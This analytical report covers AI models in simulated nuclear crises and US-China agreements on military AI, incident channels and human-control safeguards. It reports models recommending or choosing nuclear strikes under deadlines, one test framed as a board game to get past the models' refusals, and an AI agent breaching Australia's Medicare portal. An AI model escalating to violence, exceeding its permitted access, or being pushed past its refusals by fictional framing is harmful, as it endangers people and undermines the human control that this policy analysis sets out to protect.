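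Nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at the tactical level and above, Payne gives 18 percent in the main text and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix. His commentary *Shall we play a game?* (2026) applies the 25 percent figure to tactical use, which seems to be a mistake. Without a comparable figure for milder actions, it is hard to tell whether nuclear actions made opponents any less likely to de-escalate.

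### The 95 percent figure

Reports differ on what the study's most quoted figure, 95%, measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives it as the share of crises in which AI threatened to use nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* give it as the share in which AI used them in the simulations.

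In the paper itself, Payne uses the 95 percent figure twice, once for games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons and once for games in which at least one side reached the tactical level. The one game that stayed below the tactical level must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, because neither side went beyond signalling in that game.

The figure for use is probably somewhat too high, though. Payne counts every action at 450 or above as tactical use, including the options at 850 and 950, which only threaten an attack on cities. He also seems to count actions that the accident rule had raised, and a game counts if either side reached the level once. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on an internet forum, points out that even the most aggressive model took actions at this level on no more than 11 percent of its moves.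 Readers of the headlines could easily have thought that models recommend nuclear strikes 95 percent of the time.

### Deadlines, accidents and credibility

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Its median peak escalation score rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning). It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, Gemini predicted on the last turn that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces, but GPT-5.2 ordered a series of tactical nuclear strikes.

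Payne attributes the change to time pressure but concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The games with deadlines also had the most desperate prompts. One told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive and that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. A person given those instructions might well have escalated too. Payne says that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of this scenario when the game did not enforce the deadline, which would support his explanation, but the nine open-ended games he lists do not include such a game.

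Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini deliberately started one of them on the fourth turn. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose only a final warning and tactical strikes, respectively, but the accident rule turned both choices into attacks on cities. According to the forum critique, accidents could only make matters worse, yet Payne treats these wars as a sign of what GPT-5.2 was willing to do. The criticism is fair, although Payne says clearly in several places that they were accidents.

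The models' handling of accidents is more relevant to a real crisis. No model told its rival that an escalation had been accidental, even though the game prompted them to consider doing so, and the rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression.

Payne also claims that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. His evidence is the three games in which a model played itself. If the claim were true in general, it would undermine the case for using credible threats of retaliation to hold an AI agreement together.

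| Game | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear-level action | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

These three games can't show that credibility speeds up conflict. The pair with low credibility turned to nuclear weapons earliest. Of the two pairs with high credibility, one finished in seven turns and the other reached the turn limit without a nuclear strike. The scenarios also differed, since Claude played a rising power against a declining one and GPT-5.2 played out a dispute about alliances.

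Payne has stronger support for his claim that it matters what a state is credible about. In the open-ended games, rivals expected GPT-5.2 to show restraint and exploited it. Under an arms control agreement, a state needs a different reputation, for keeping to the limits while the other side does and responding when it doesn't.

### The same model under different rules

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 short scenarios written by specialists in international relations. They varied the country each model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

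Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a much starker choice. Each model advised the only nuclear power in a dispute over an invented resource and had to pick one final move after nine scripted rounds. A nuclear launch would win immediately, with no chance of retaliation. In the prompt, Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians. Five of the models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs, even when their side was going to win anyway.

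| Test of GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|
| One question about a crisis (Jensen and colleagues) | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Game without a deadline (Payne) | Tactical level in 17% of games |
| Game with a deadline (Payne) | Tactical level in 100% of games |
| Final move against a defenceless rival (Touchent) | Launch in 93 to 100% of runs |

A model has more chances to use nuclear weapons in a long game than in a single question. If it had a 2 percent chance of using them on each turn, it would do so at least once in about 35 percent of 22-turn games, the average length of Payne's open-ended games. So GPT-5.2's behaviour in the open-ended games is no more aggressive than its answers to Jensen and colleagues would suggest. Payne's deadline games averaged only 11 turns, for which the same calculation gives about 20 percent. But GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in all eight deadline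 games, so something about them made it far more aggressive.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the goal the game sets. The two researchers, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players. The players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and at first they also set their own aims. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

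League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model, varying only the goals and the form of the moves. This experiment would take few resources, but surprisingly, nobody seems to have done it.

Models also differ under identical rules, so a game's goal can't fully explain their behavior. When neither side was ahead in Touchent's test, Mistral Large 3 launched in every English run and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Probably the goal determines how much a model gains by escalating, and the model's training determines how readily it escalates for that gain.

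### Prompts that raised or lowered escalation

If a prompt can make a model more aggressive, another might make it less so. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral version of the simulation by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Before each move, they asked it to write private thoughts about how to de-escalate, which cut its average escalation score by 57 percent. A prompt about balancing goals against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28 percent, and a short summary of research on escalation cut it by 8 percent.

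They also lowered the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Turning it down almost to zero cut the score by 48 percent. The model took about six nuclear actions over ten runs in the original set-up and none with the de-escalation prompt.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model is too little evidence for that. Their imaginary countries still escalated over the 14 days, though less, and the study did not measure whether the countries achieved their other aims. The approach also relies on staff officers adding a sentence about de-escalation, which they could leave out.

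Changes that look irrelevant, such as the language of the prompt, can matter just as much. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning in Touchent's test, it launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate fell from 53 percent in English to 13 percent in Japanese. To find out why, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese.

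Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons dwell more on the victims. In English, Sonnet launched in one of the 13 runs in which it mentioned moral considerations and in 11 of the 17 in which it didn't. The instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, so asking a model to think harder doesn't necessarily make it more careful.

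Jensen and colleagues found that wording had a smaller effect. When they added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible, three of the eight models chose nuclear options 4 to 8 percentage points more often. The country the models advised made a bigger difference. They recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Yet Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier study of escalation and other foreign-policy choices in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

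### What these simulations can show

A model may also behave differently because it treats the exercise as fiction. Touchent presented the test as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. The high launch rates may therefore be a poor guide to how these models would respond to a real emergency. Refusal is also a weak safeguard, since someone who describes a real crisis as an exercise might get an answer.

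Sometimes a model may be repeating history or Cold War strategy books instead of reasoning about the crisis. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Such a model will be least useful in a crisis unlike any before it. Running the same model a thousand times won't reveal the problem, because every run has the same bias.

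People escalate in wargames too. League and Dawson note that games push human players towards action in a way that real life does not. Some human groups in the wargames by Schneider and colleagues launched nuclear attacks. Payne's models used nuclear weapons far more often, but he had no human players, so nobody knows what experienced officials would do under his rules, which award territory to the more aggressive side. He compares the models with real states, none of which has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But their leaders would have had to live with the consequences, and Payne accepts that 80 years may be too short to show how strong the taboo against using them is.

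The difference between models and people looks smaller where researchers have human results for comparison. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models made similar choices to people in the first rounds but diverged later. They mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with the models' ruthlessness in Payne's games.

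Developers have since replaced all three models Payne tested, and Claude Sonnet 4 was already nine months old when he published, so his ranking is of little use for choosing a system now. Sensitivity to the details of a scenario is more likely to persist, because researchers have found it in some form since 2024 in models from many companies.

### What this means for decision-support systems

An officer who asks a model for advice will usually ask once. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent of the questions, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A system could expose unreliable advice by asking the model several times and showing the officer how much the answers vary. Consistent advice could still be unsafe. Gemini gave the most consistent answers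 and also recommended nuclear use most often, though still in under 2 percent of cases.

The officer's instructions also affect the model's advice. Military staffs work towards objectives and under time pressure, the conditions in which GPT-5.2 stopped showing restraint. A navy that tested a model only on open-ended questions could misjudge how it would advise a captain who had 100 seconds and orders to hold a reef.

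Limiting models to a narrower role, such as predicting what the other side will do, would still carry risks. In Payne's games, between 51 and 66 percent of their predictions were close to the rival's actual move. But they relied heavily on past behaviour, so they made their worst mistakes when a restrained rival suddenly changed course. A model that had learned from decades of Chinese restraint could make the same mistake about a war over Taiwan. When Jensen and colleagues reviewed a sample of answers in detail, a quarter of those that advised China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The policy is reasonable evidence about Chinese intentions, but an American planner would not want to rely on it alone.

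A system that offers a minister only fixed options can also leave out good advice. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice. On arms control, where the original options were to cooperate or not, the models took the extra choice in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Most successful treaties have relied on conditional cooperation.

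None of these experiments tested whether officials would follow a model's advice. Automation bias suggests that some would, especially under time pressure, but an experienced commander might immediately reject a recommendation to threaten nuclear war. A more likely danger is that a model lists a nuclear threat among five reasonable-looking options, and officials who would never have raised the idea themselves begin to discuss it.

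## Agreements and communication channels between governments

Governments have begun to promise each other that people will keep control of such decisions. The United States and China have reached three understandings on AI since 2024 but have not published a jointly signed text of any of them. Each government describes the understandings in its own documents, and the descriptions differ.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

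| Date and place | American account | Chinese account | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same commitment | Political statement with no means of checking |
| September 2026, Washington | An "SI Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" | Talks begun, no sign that the channel is open |
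| November 2026, Shenzhen | No "major military operation" without a human | AI must remain "under human control" | Spoken understanding with no published details |

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first commitment on 16 November 2024. According to the White House account, which Lonergan quotes, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the final decision, not the steps before it. It would have allowed VRYAN, the Soviet program that gave leaders biased estimates of the risk of an American attack, because VRYAN did not make decisions. The United States had already gone further on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing a president's nuclear decision as well as to carrying it out.

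The September measures came out of Xi's visit to Washington. Donald Trump dislikes the term "AI" and has renamed the technology "super intelligence", or SI. American officials now use the name for all AI, although researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for far more advanced systems. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to the new name. Yet Chinese officials kept "AI" in their own text, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model could argue that it was not an SI incident.

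China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States discussed AI under their trade consultation mechanism for the first time in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Biden's officials had held one round of AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024. The next exchange was due "by November" according to the American text and "in November" according to the Chinese text. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

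Neither government appears to have announced that a separate November round took place. On 24 November, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, Gilad Abiri still described the round as scheduled. Washington could count the Shenzhen summit of 19 November as the exchange, because Trump and Xi discussed AI there. But comparing test methods would require a meeting of specialists.

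The Shenzhen understanding is the vaguest of the three. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Elsewhere in the interview he spoke only of "major" military actions and operations. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention military operations. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but Beijing could drop the military commitment without contradicting Xinhua's account. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

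The understanding's effect depends heavily on what counts as a major operation. A destroyer that shoots down a drone has not launched one, and the unit that then hits the drone's launch site probably has not either. If two automated systems each reply with 20 percent more force than they received, the exchange can escalate without any single reply looking major. An officer who approves a recommendation within seconds also counts as "involved", so the understanding would have little effect unless each armed force had rules on how much time and information officers must have before approving.

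### The United Nations and autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen summit, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts now have two years to draft a text, but the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

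The conference works by consensus, so one determined government can block a text. A narrow definition of autonomous weapons could do as much damage. In earlier papers for these talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A ban based on that definition would probably not cover a weapon with a working off switch.

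The talks are about weapons that select and attack targets without further human input. They mostly don't cover software like Maven, which recommends targets to people, though such software could speed up a crisis just as much.

The two main powers also disagree about where AI rules should come from. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry is willing to keep talking to Washington but wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Any limits on how American and Chinese forces use AI against each other over the next two years will therefore have to come from the two governments themselves.

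### What an incident channel has to specify

An incident channel does little good unless officials know in advance when to use it. In September, Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. By 17 November, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

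The trigger for a report is probably the hardest part to agree on. If the two sides report only incidents that cause serious damage, they will miss a model that has escaped its developer's control but has not yet hurt anyone. If they report all misbehaviour, the duty officers will soon stop reading the reports. Political differences also make agreement harder. Lonergan points out that China regards AI as a risk to Communist Party rule as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore want to report a chatbot that spreads forbidden political opinions, which Washington would not consider an incident.

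Someone with authority must be able to answer at any hour, because an alert about a runaway cyberattack would do no good if nobody read it until after the weekend. The deadline should depend on how fast the danger can spread, perhaps an hour for software moving through another country's networks and several days for a flaw that testers have found in a model. In the first message, the sender could give only the system's identity, whether it is still running and what the other side should block, since a fuller account might reveal how the model works or how the sender's intelligence services noticed the problem.

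The receiver also has to know the message is genuine. Anyone can now use AI to imitate a minister's voice, and a forged alert could cause the panic the channel is meant to prevent. The two governments would have to exchange encryption keys in person, send regular test messages and agree on a second route for confirming an alarm.

Some people in Beijing seem to want firm rules. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, argues in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that China and the United States must agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information. It also calls for consequences if either side fails to report, which goes beyond anything in the September texts.

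Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body that would write shared definitions, exchange routine information, set the procedure for alerts and review each incident afterwards. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. Technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and company representatives would sit in subgroups, and existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world. Regular meetings would also help because officials who already know each other can more easily judge whether an odd message is sincere. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly.

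With a working channel, a government's silence would also become evidence of an attack. Suppose China finds an American AI agent in a government network and thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose Washington would report 90 percent of accidents in time and would falsely report 30 percent of deliberate attacks as accidents. The probability of an attack would then fall from 50 to 25 percent if China received a report, and rise to about 88 percent if it did not.

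That inference is dangerous if American officials do not know about the accident. If they learned of only half of all accidents in time to report them, the correct figure after silence would be 58 percent, but a Chinese analyst who trusted the channel would still arrive at 88 percent.

### The breach in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

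A channel like the one announced in September might not have shortened the delay. The breach had minor effects, so it could have fallen below a threshold for serious incidents. Washington also could not have passed on a warning it had not received. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But the state's definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the reports go to state officials. China requires operators of critical systems to report serious cyber incidents on their own networks within an hour, but this does not cover harm a Chinese company's AI does to someone else's network.

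Australia, as an American ally, could accept at little risk that the breach was an accident. If the same agent had entered a Chinese health database, investigators who traced it to an American company might have spent three months treating the breach as espionage. A US-China channel therefore needs domestic rules requiring a developer to report such a breach to its own government within a day or two. These rules would not help until the developer noticed the breach, so the speed of any warning depends first on how closely companies monitor their agents.

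### What Cold War measures achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters. To save time, Khrushchev announced his final offer over Radio Moscow. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, the "hotline". They chose teleprinters because written messages would be less likely to be hasty or mistranslated. Staff manned both ends around the clock and sent test messages every hour, and each side supplied encryption keys through its embassy. The negotiators settled almost everything in advance except when to use the line, which they left to the leaders.

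The hotline was useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship USS Liberty, in what Israel called a mistake, and aircraft took off from an American carrier to investigate. Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used the same line to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. Faster communication made no difference, because Carter already understood what the Soviet Union was doing.

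A less famous 1971 agreement is a closer model for AI incidents. Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and to report unidentified objects on their missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Because they had listed these events in advance, officials did not have to decide under pressure whether a problem justified an embarrassing call.

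The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with behaviour as well as communication. American and Soviet warships had long shadowed and harassed each other, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships two days in a row. Under the agreement, crews kept a safe distance, used agreed signals and stopped aiming guns and missiles at each other in mock attacks. Senior officers met every year to discuss complaints in private. In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less common than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations may explain part of the early fall, but by 1985 relations had been poor for years. Neither navy had to give up ships or weapons, which probably helped the agreement outlive détente.

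The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement promoted safer seamanship, but it could not stop deliberate collisions. In 1988 two Soviet ships, whose captains were following orders, bumped American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed and the Americans insisted on crossing.

### Calls that nobody answered

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct line since 1998, and their defence ministries since 2008. In April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane and forced it to land on Hainan, American diplomats telephoned Chinese officials for hours without reaching anyone. Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The following February, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary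 Lloyd Austin asked for a call the same day, but his Chinese counterpart declined. Xi Jinping agreed to resume high-level military talks only in November 2023.

Chinese officers probably leave American hotline calls unanswered for several reasons. They need instructions from the party leadership before they can discuss anything of substance, and the leaders may still be making up their minds. Refusing a call is also a way to show anger. Some Chinese strategists argue that a dependable hotline would encourage American commanders to take more risks near China's coast. Better equipment would solve none of these problems. A requirement only to acknowledge a message within half an hour might help when officers are waiting for instructions, since a junior officer could do that without them.

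The Chinese and US armed forces are talking again, and their crisis communication working group met for the fourth time on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). This is encouraging, but Beijing has cancelled military talks before, in the kind of crisis they are meant for. An AI channel run through trade officials might survive a military dispute, though it would be just as vulnerable to one over tariffs or chips.

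### Confidence-building and its critics

Lonergan classes the September measures as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that reduce secrecy or make communication easier. She does not consider them arms control, because they do not slow AI development in either country or alter the balance of power, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. These limits also make the measures easier to keep, because a government gains little by secretly breaking a promise to talk.

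Others want the talks to achieve more. The Center for American Progress wanted Washington to bring up the pacing of frontier AI in September, because some of the groups needed to work out the details may not engage until a government shows interest. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the two sides to define red lines on issues such as cyber operations, model theft and autonomous military escalation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses McGuire's and Triolo's proposals and concludes that both exceed what the next phase can reasonably deliver.

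That is probably right about McGuire's plan, since limits on development would need verification that neither side has accepted. It seems less right about Triolo's, because to decide which events should trigger an alert, officials must discuss which events would alarm them most, and that is close to discussing red lines.

Abiri complains in Caixin that an alert comes only after something has gone wrong. He would next address what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, suggests starting with misuse by terrorists and criminals, including AI-enabled cyber incidents. This looks like the most promising first topic because such a narrow deal is the easiest to sustain.

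Some in Washington doubt that China will keep its word. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, wanted the September summit to include a check on whether China had carried out its earlier commitments, and it warned against strategic concessions. There is a precedent for this worry. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama pledged that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, though the decline had begun before the pledge. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. But this objection applies less to a communication channel than to a limit on AI, since Washington would lose little if Beijing failed to use the channel.

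Asia Times (2026) reports that many Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and expected tighter American controls whatever happened. The remote-access rule of November is unlikely to have changed their minds.

Existing channels have not removed this distrust, because each side's efforts to deter the other also look threatening. The Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* recommends small unilateral steps that have few domestic drawbacks and that the other side might reciprocate. On AI, either government could begin by publishing the conditions under which it would send an alert. It could do this without a negotiated text, and the other side would at least learn when to expect an alert.

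### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes, as a confidence-building measure, an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, inspired by the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Most of the 1972 rules would carry over, including safe distances, notice of dangerous exercises and a yearly meeting about complaints. New rules might require each side to mark vessels operating without a crew, so that a captain would know that nobody aboard could answer a hail.

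The two sides could also limit how machines return fire. In the earlier example, sensors overestimate every blow by 20 percent. If both navies programmed their systems to reply with at most 80 percent of the force that the sensors reported, each blow would be at most 0.96 times as strong as the last. After 30 moves, the blows would have shrunk to no more than about 29 percent of their original strength. Neither navy could check the other's code, but both could watch how the other's drones behaved in minor encounters, as they watch ships now. They would still have to trust that the software would behave the same way in a war.

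Drones also tempt commanders to take new risks. In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines, which they would hardly have dared to do to a crewed submarine. They returned it five days later, and the dispute was easier to settle because nobody had been hurt.

China's record on existing rules is a reason for caution. In 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on rules for safe behaviour when their ships meet at sea, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft. But the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Beijing objects in principle to American surveillance near its coast and suspects that safety rules help to legitimise it, and it would have the same objection to an agreement on drones. However, China now has large uncrewed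 forces of its own to lose, and an accident between uncrewed machines is harder to explain away because there is no captain to blame. A drone agreement has the best chance of working of the further proposals, because both sides can see violations without inspections.

### Pledges not to attack data centres or nuclear command

India and Pakistan have shown that rivals can keep a promise to leave certain targets alone. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites. They exchanged lists again in January 2026, eight months after a four-day conflict in which they fired missiles at each other's air bases.

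The United States and China could exchange similar lists of data centres and pledge not to attack them. The law of war already protects civilian buildings, so the pledge would add the most protection in peacetime, when a government might consider covert sabotage. Publishing the locations would reveal little, since satellites can already find the large sites. Deciding what to list would be harder. Soldiers and civilians often share a cloud, so a government could list a site that ran military software in order to shield it. An enemy that discovered this would have little reason to respect the rest of the list. A short list of sites with no military customers would be more credible, but operators would first have to separate their military work.

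The pledge would also undercut MAIM, which depends on each side being able to sabotage the other's dangerous AI projects. Governments could try to exempt those projects, but they would need to agree on which projects are dangerous, and MAIM has no agreed definition. A pledge that covered only essential services such as hospitals and payments would avoid this conflict and still protect many people.

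Nuclear command networks are the more important case. A leader who suspects that an enemy has broken into them may have reason to order retaliation early, fearing that a later order would not get through. Both countries would benefit from removing that fear. But spies may also enter these networks, and someone who finds their code cannot immediately tell whether it is meant for espionage or sabotage. A useful pledge would therefore have to forbid both, and neither side could verify that the other was keeping it.

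China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so in a war over Taiwan, American forces trying to stop conventional strikes on their ships might attack communications that Chinese nuclear units also use. Chinese leaders could take this for the start of an attempt to disarm them. A pledge not to attack nuclear communications would be most credible for networks that serve only nuclear forces, and both militaries would have to build more of those networks before the pledge could cover much.

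## Limits built into military systems and command procedures

A promise to keep humans in control has no effect until armed forces write it into their software and their orders. The Shenzhen understanding left that work to the two militaries. Some of the necessary rules already exist, mostly on the American side, but they have large gaps.

### What human control requires

Human control means that a person with enough time and information decides whether to use force and can stop it. That person should be a named officer with the authority to refuse. If approving a strike takes one keystroke and refusing it takes a call to an admiral, a tired officer will usually approve.

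The officer also needs more time than the checks take. If checking an alarm takes four minutes, nobody can usefully control the decision to shoot down a missile that is 100 seconds away. A commander can still control it by deciding before the patrol what the ship may fire at, at what range and for how long. Navies have worked this way for decades with guns that automatically shoot at incoming missiles.

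Some of the officer's information must come from outside the system giving the advice. If one program classified the radar track, drew the map and wrote the recommendation, a mistake in the classification will also appear on the map, so checking the map won't reveal it. Finally, the officer must still be able to stop the action at that point. Crews cannot recall most missiles, so the last chance to stop them is before launch.

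An officer who approves a machine's advice may have the authority to reject it but lack the time or information to judge it. Experiments suggest that even time and good information may not be enough to catch the machine's mistakes. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, the students who had it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

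Adding a second officer may not reduce errors caused by automation bias. In a follow-up study in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. Training people about the bias made them less likely to follow an automated aid's wrong instructions, but they still missed problems that the aid had missed.

Results from students in a laboratory may not apply to naval officers, since experience seems to matter. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew more were better calibrated. None of these experiments put anybody in danger, so they are probably a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size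 in combat.

Armed forces could measure how often officers catch a machine's mistakes by planting false recommendations in exercises, much as airport security services insert images of guns into X-rays of real bags. If officers rejected only 10 of 100 planted errors, requiring their approval would stop a tenth of the machine's mistakes.

### Seven safeguards

The safeguards below would give people a better chance to intervene or make it less likely that they need to. A "rung" is a step on the escalation ladder, which runs from protest to all-out war.

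| Safeguard | Failure it answers | Cost in speed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automated retaliation | Two systems drive each other to escalate | Minutes for each counterattack | Officers approve everything |
| No AI in the nuclear launch decision | A software error launches a weapon | Almost none | Bad AI warnings mislead the leaders who decide |
| Limits on area, duration and targets | A weapon attacks something its commander never considered | None inside the limits, a new approval outside them | Targets move, or commanders set the limits too wide |
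| Forced pause before a higher rung | Fighting outruns the leaders | The length of the pause | Leaders waive it, or the enemy exploits it |
| Confirmation by independent sensors | A false or forged alarm | Seconds to an hour | The sensors share a fault |
| Safe default when communications fail | A weapon acts on outdated orders | Possibly the whole mission | The enemy jams the link on purpose |
| Testing under deadlines and accidents | Software shows restraint only in calm conditions | Months before deployment, none in combat | Tests miss rare failures |

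A ban on automated retaliation would still allow software to intercept a missile within seconds, but a person would have to approve a strike on the launch site. Defense and retaliation are harder to distinguish in cyberspace, where a defender may stop an attack by disabling the server it seems to come from, and the server's owner may regard that as an attack.

The Brookings Institution's *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, contains two proposals, one by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and the other by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously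 or to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

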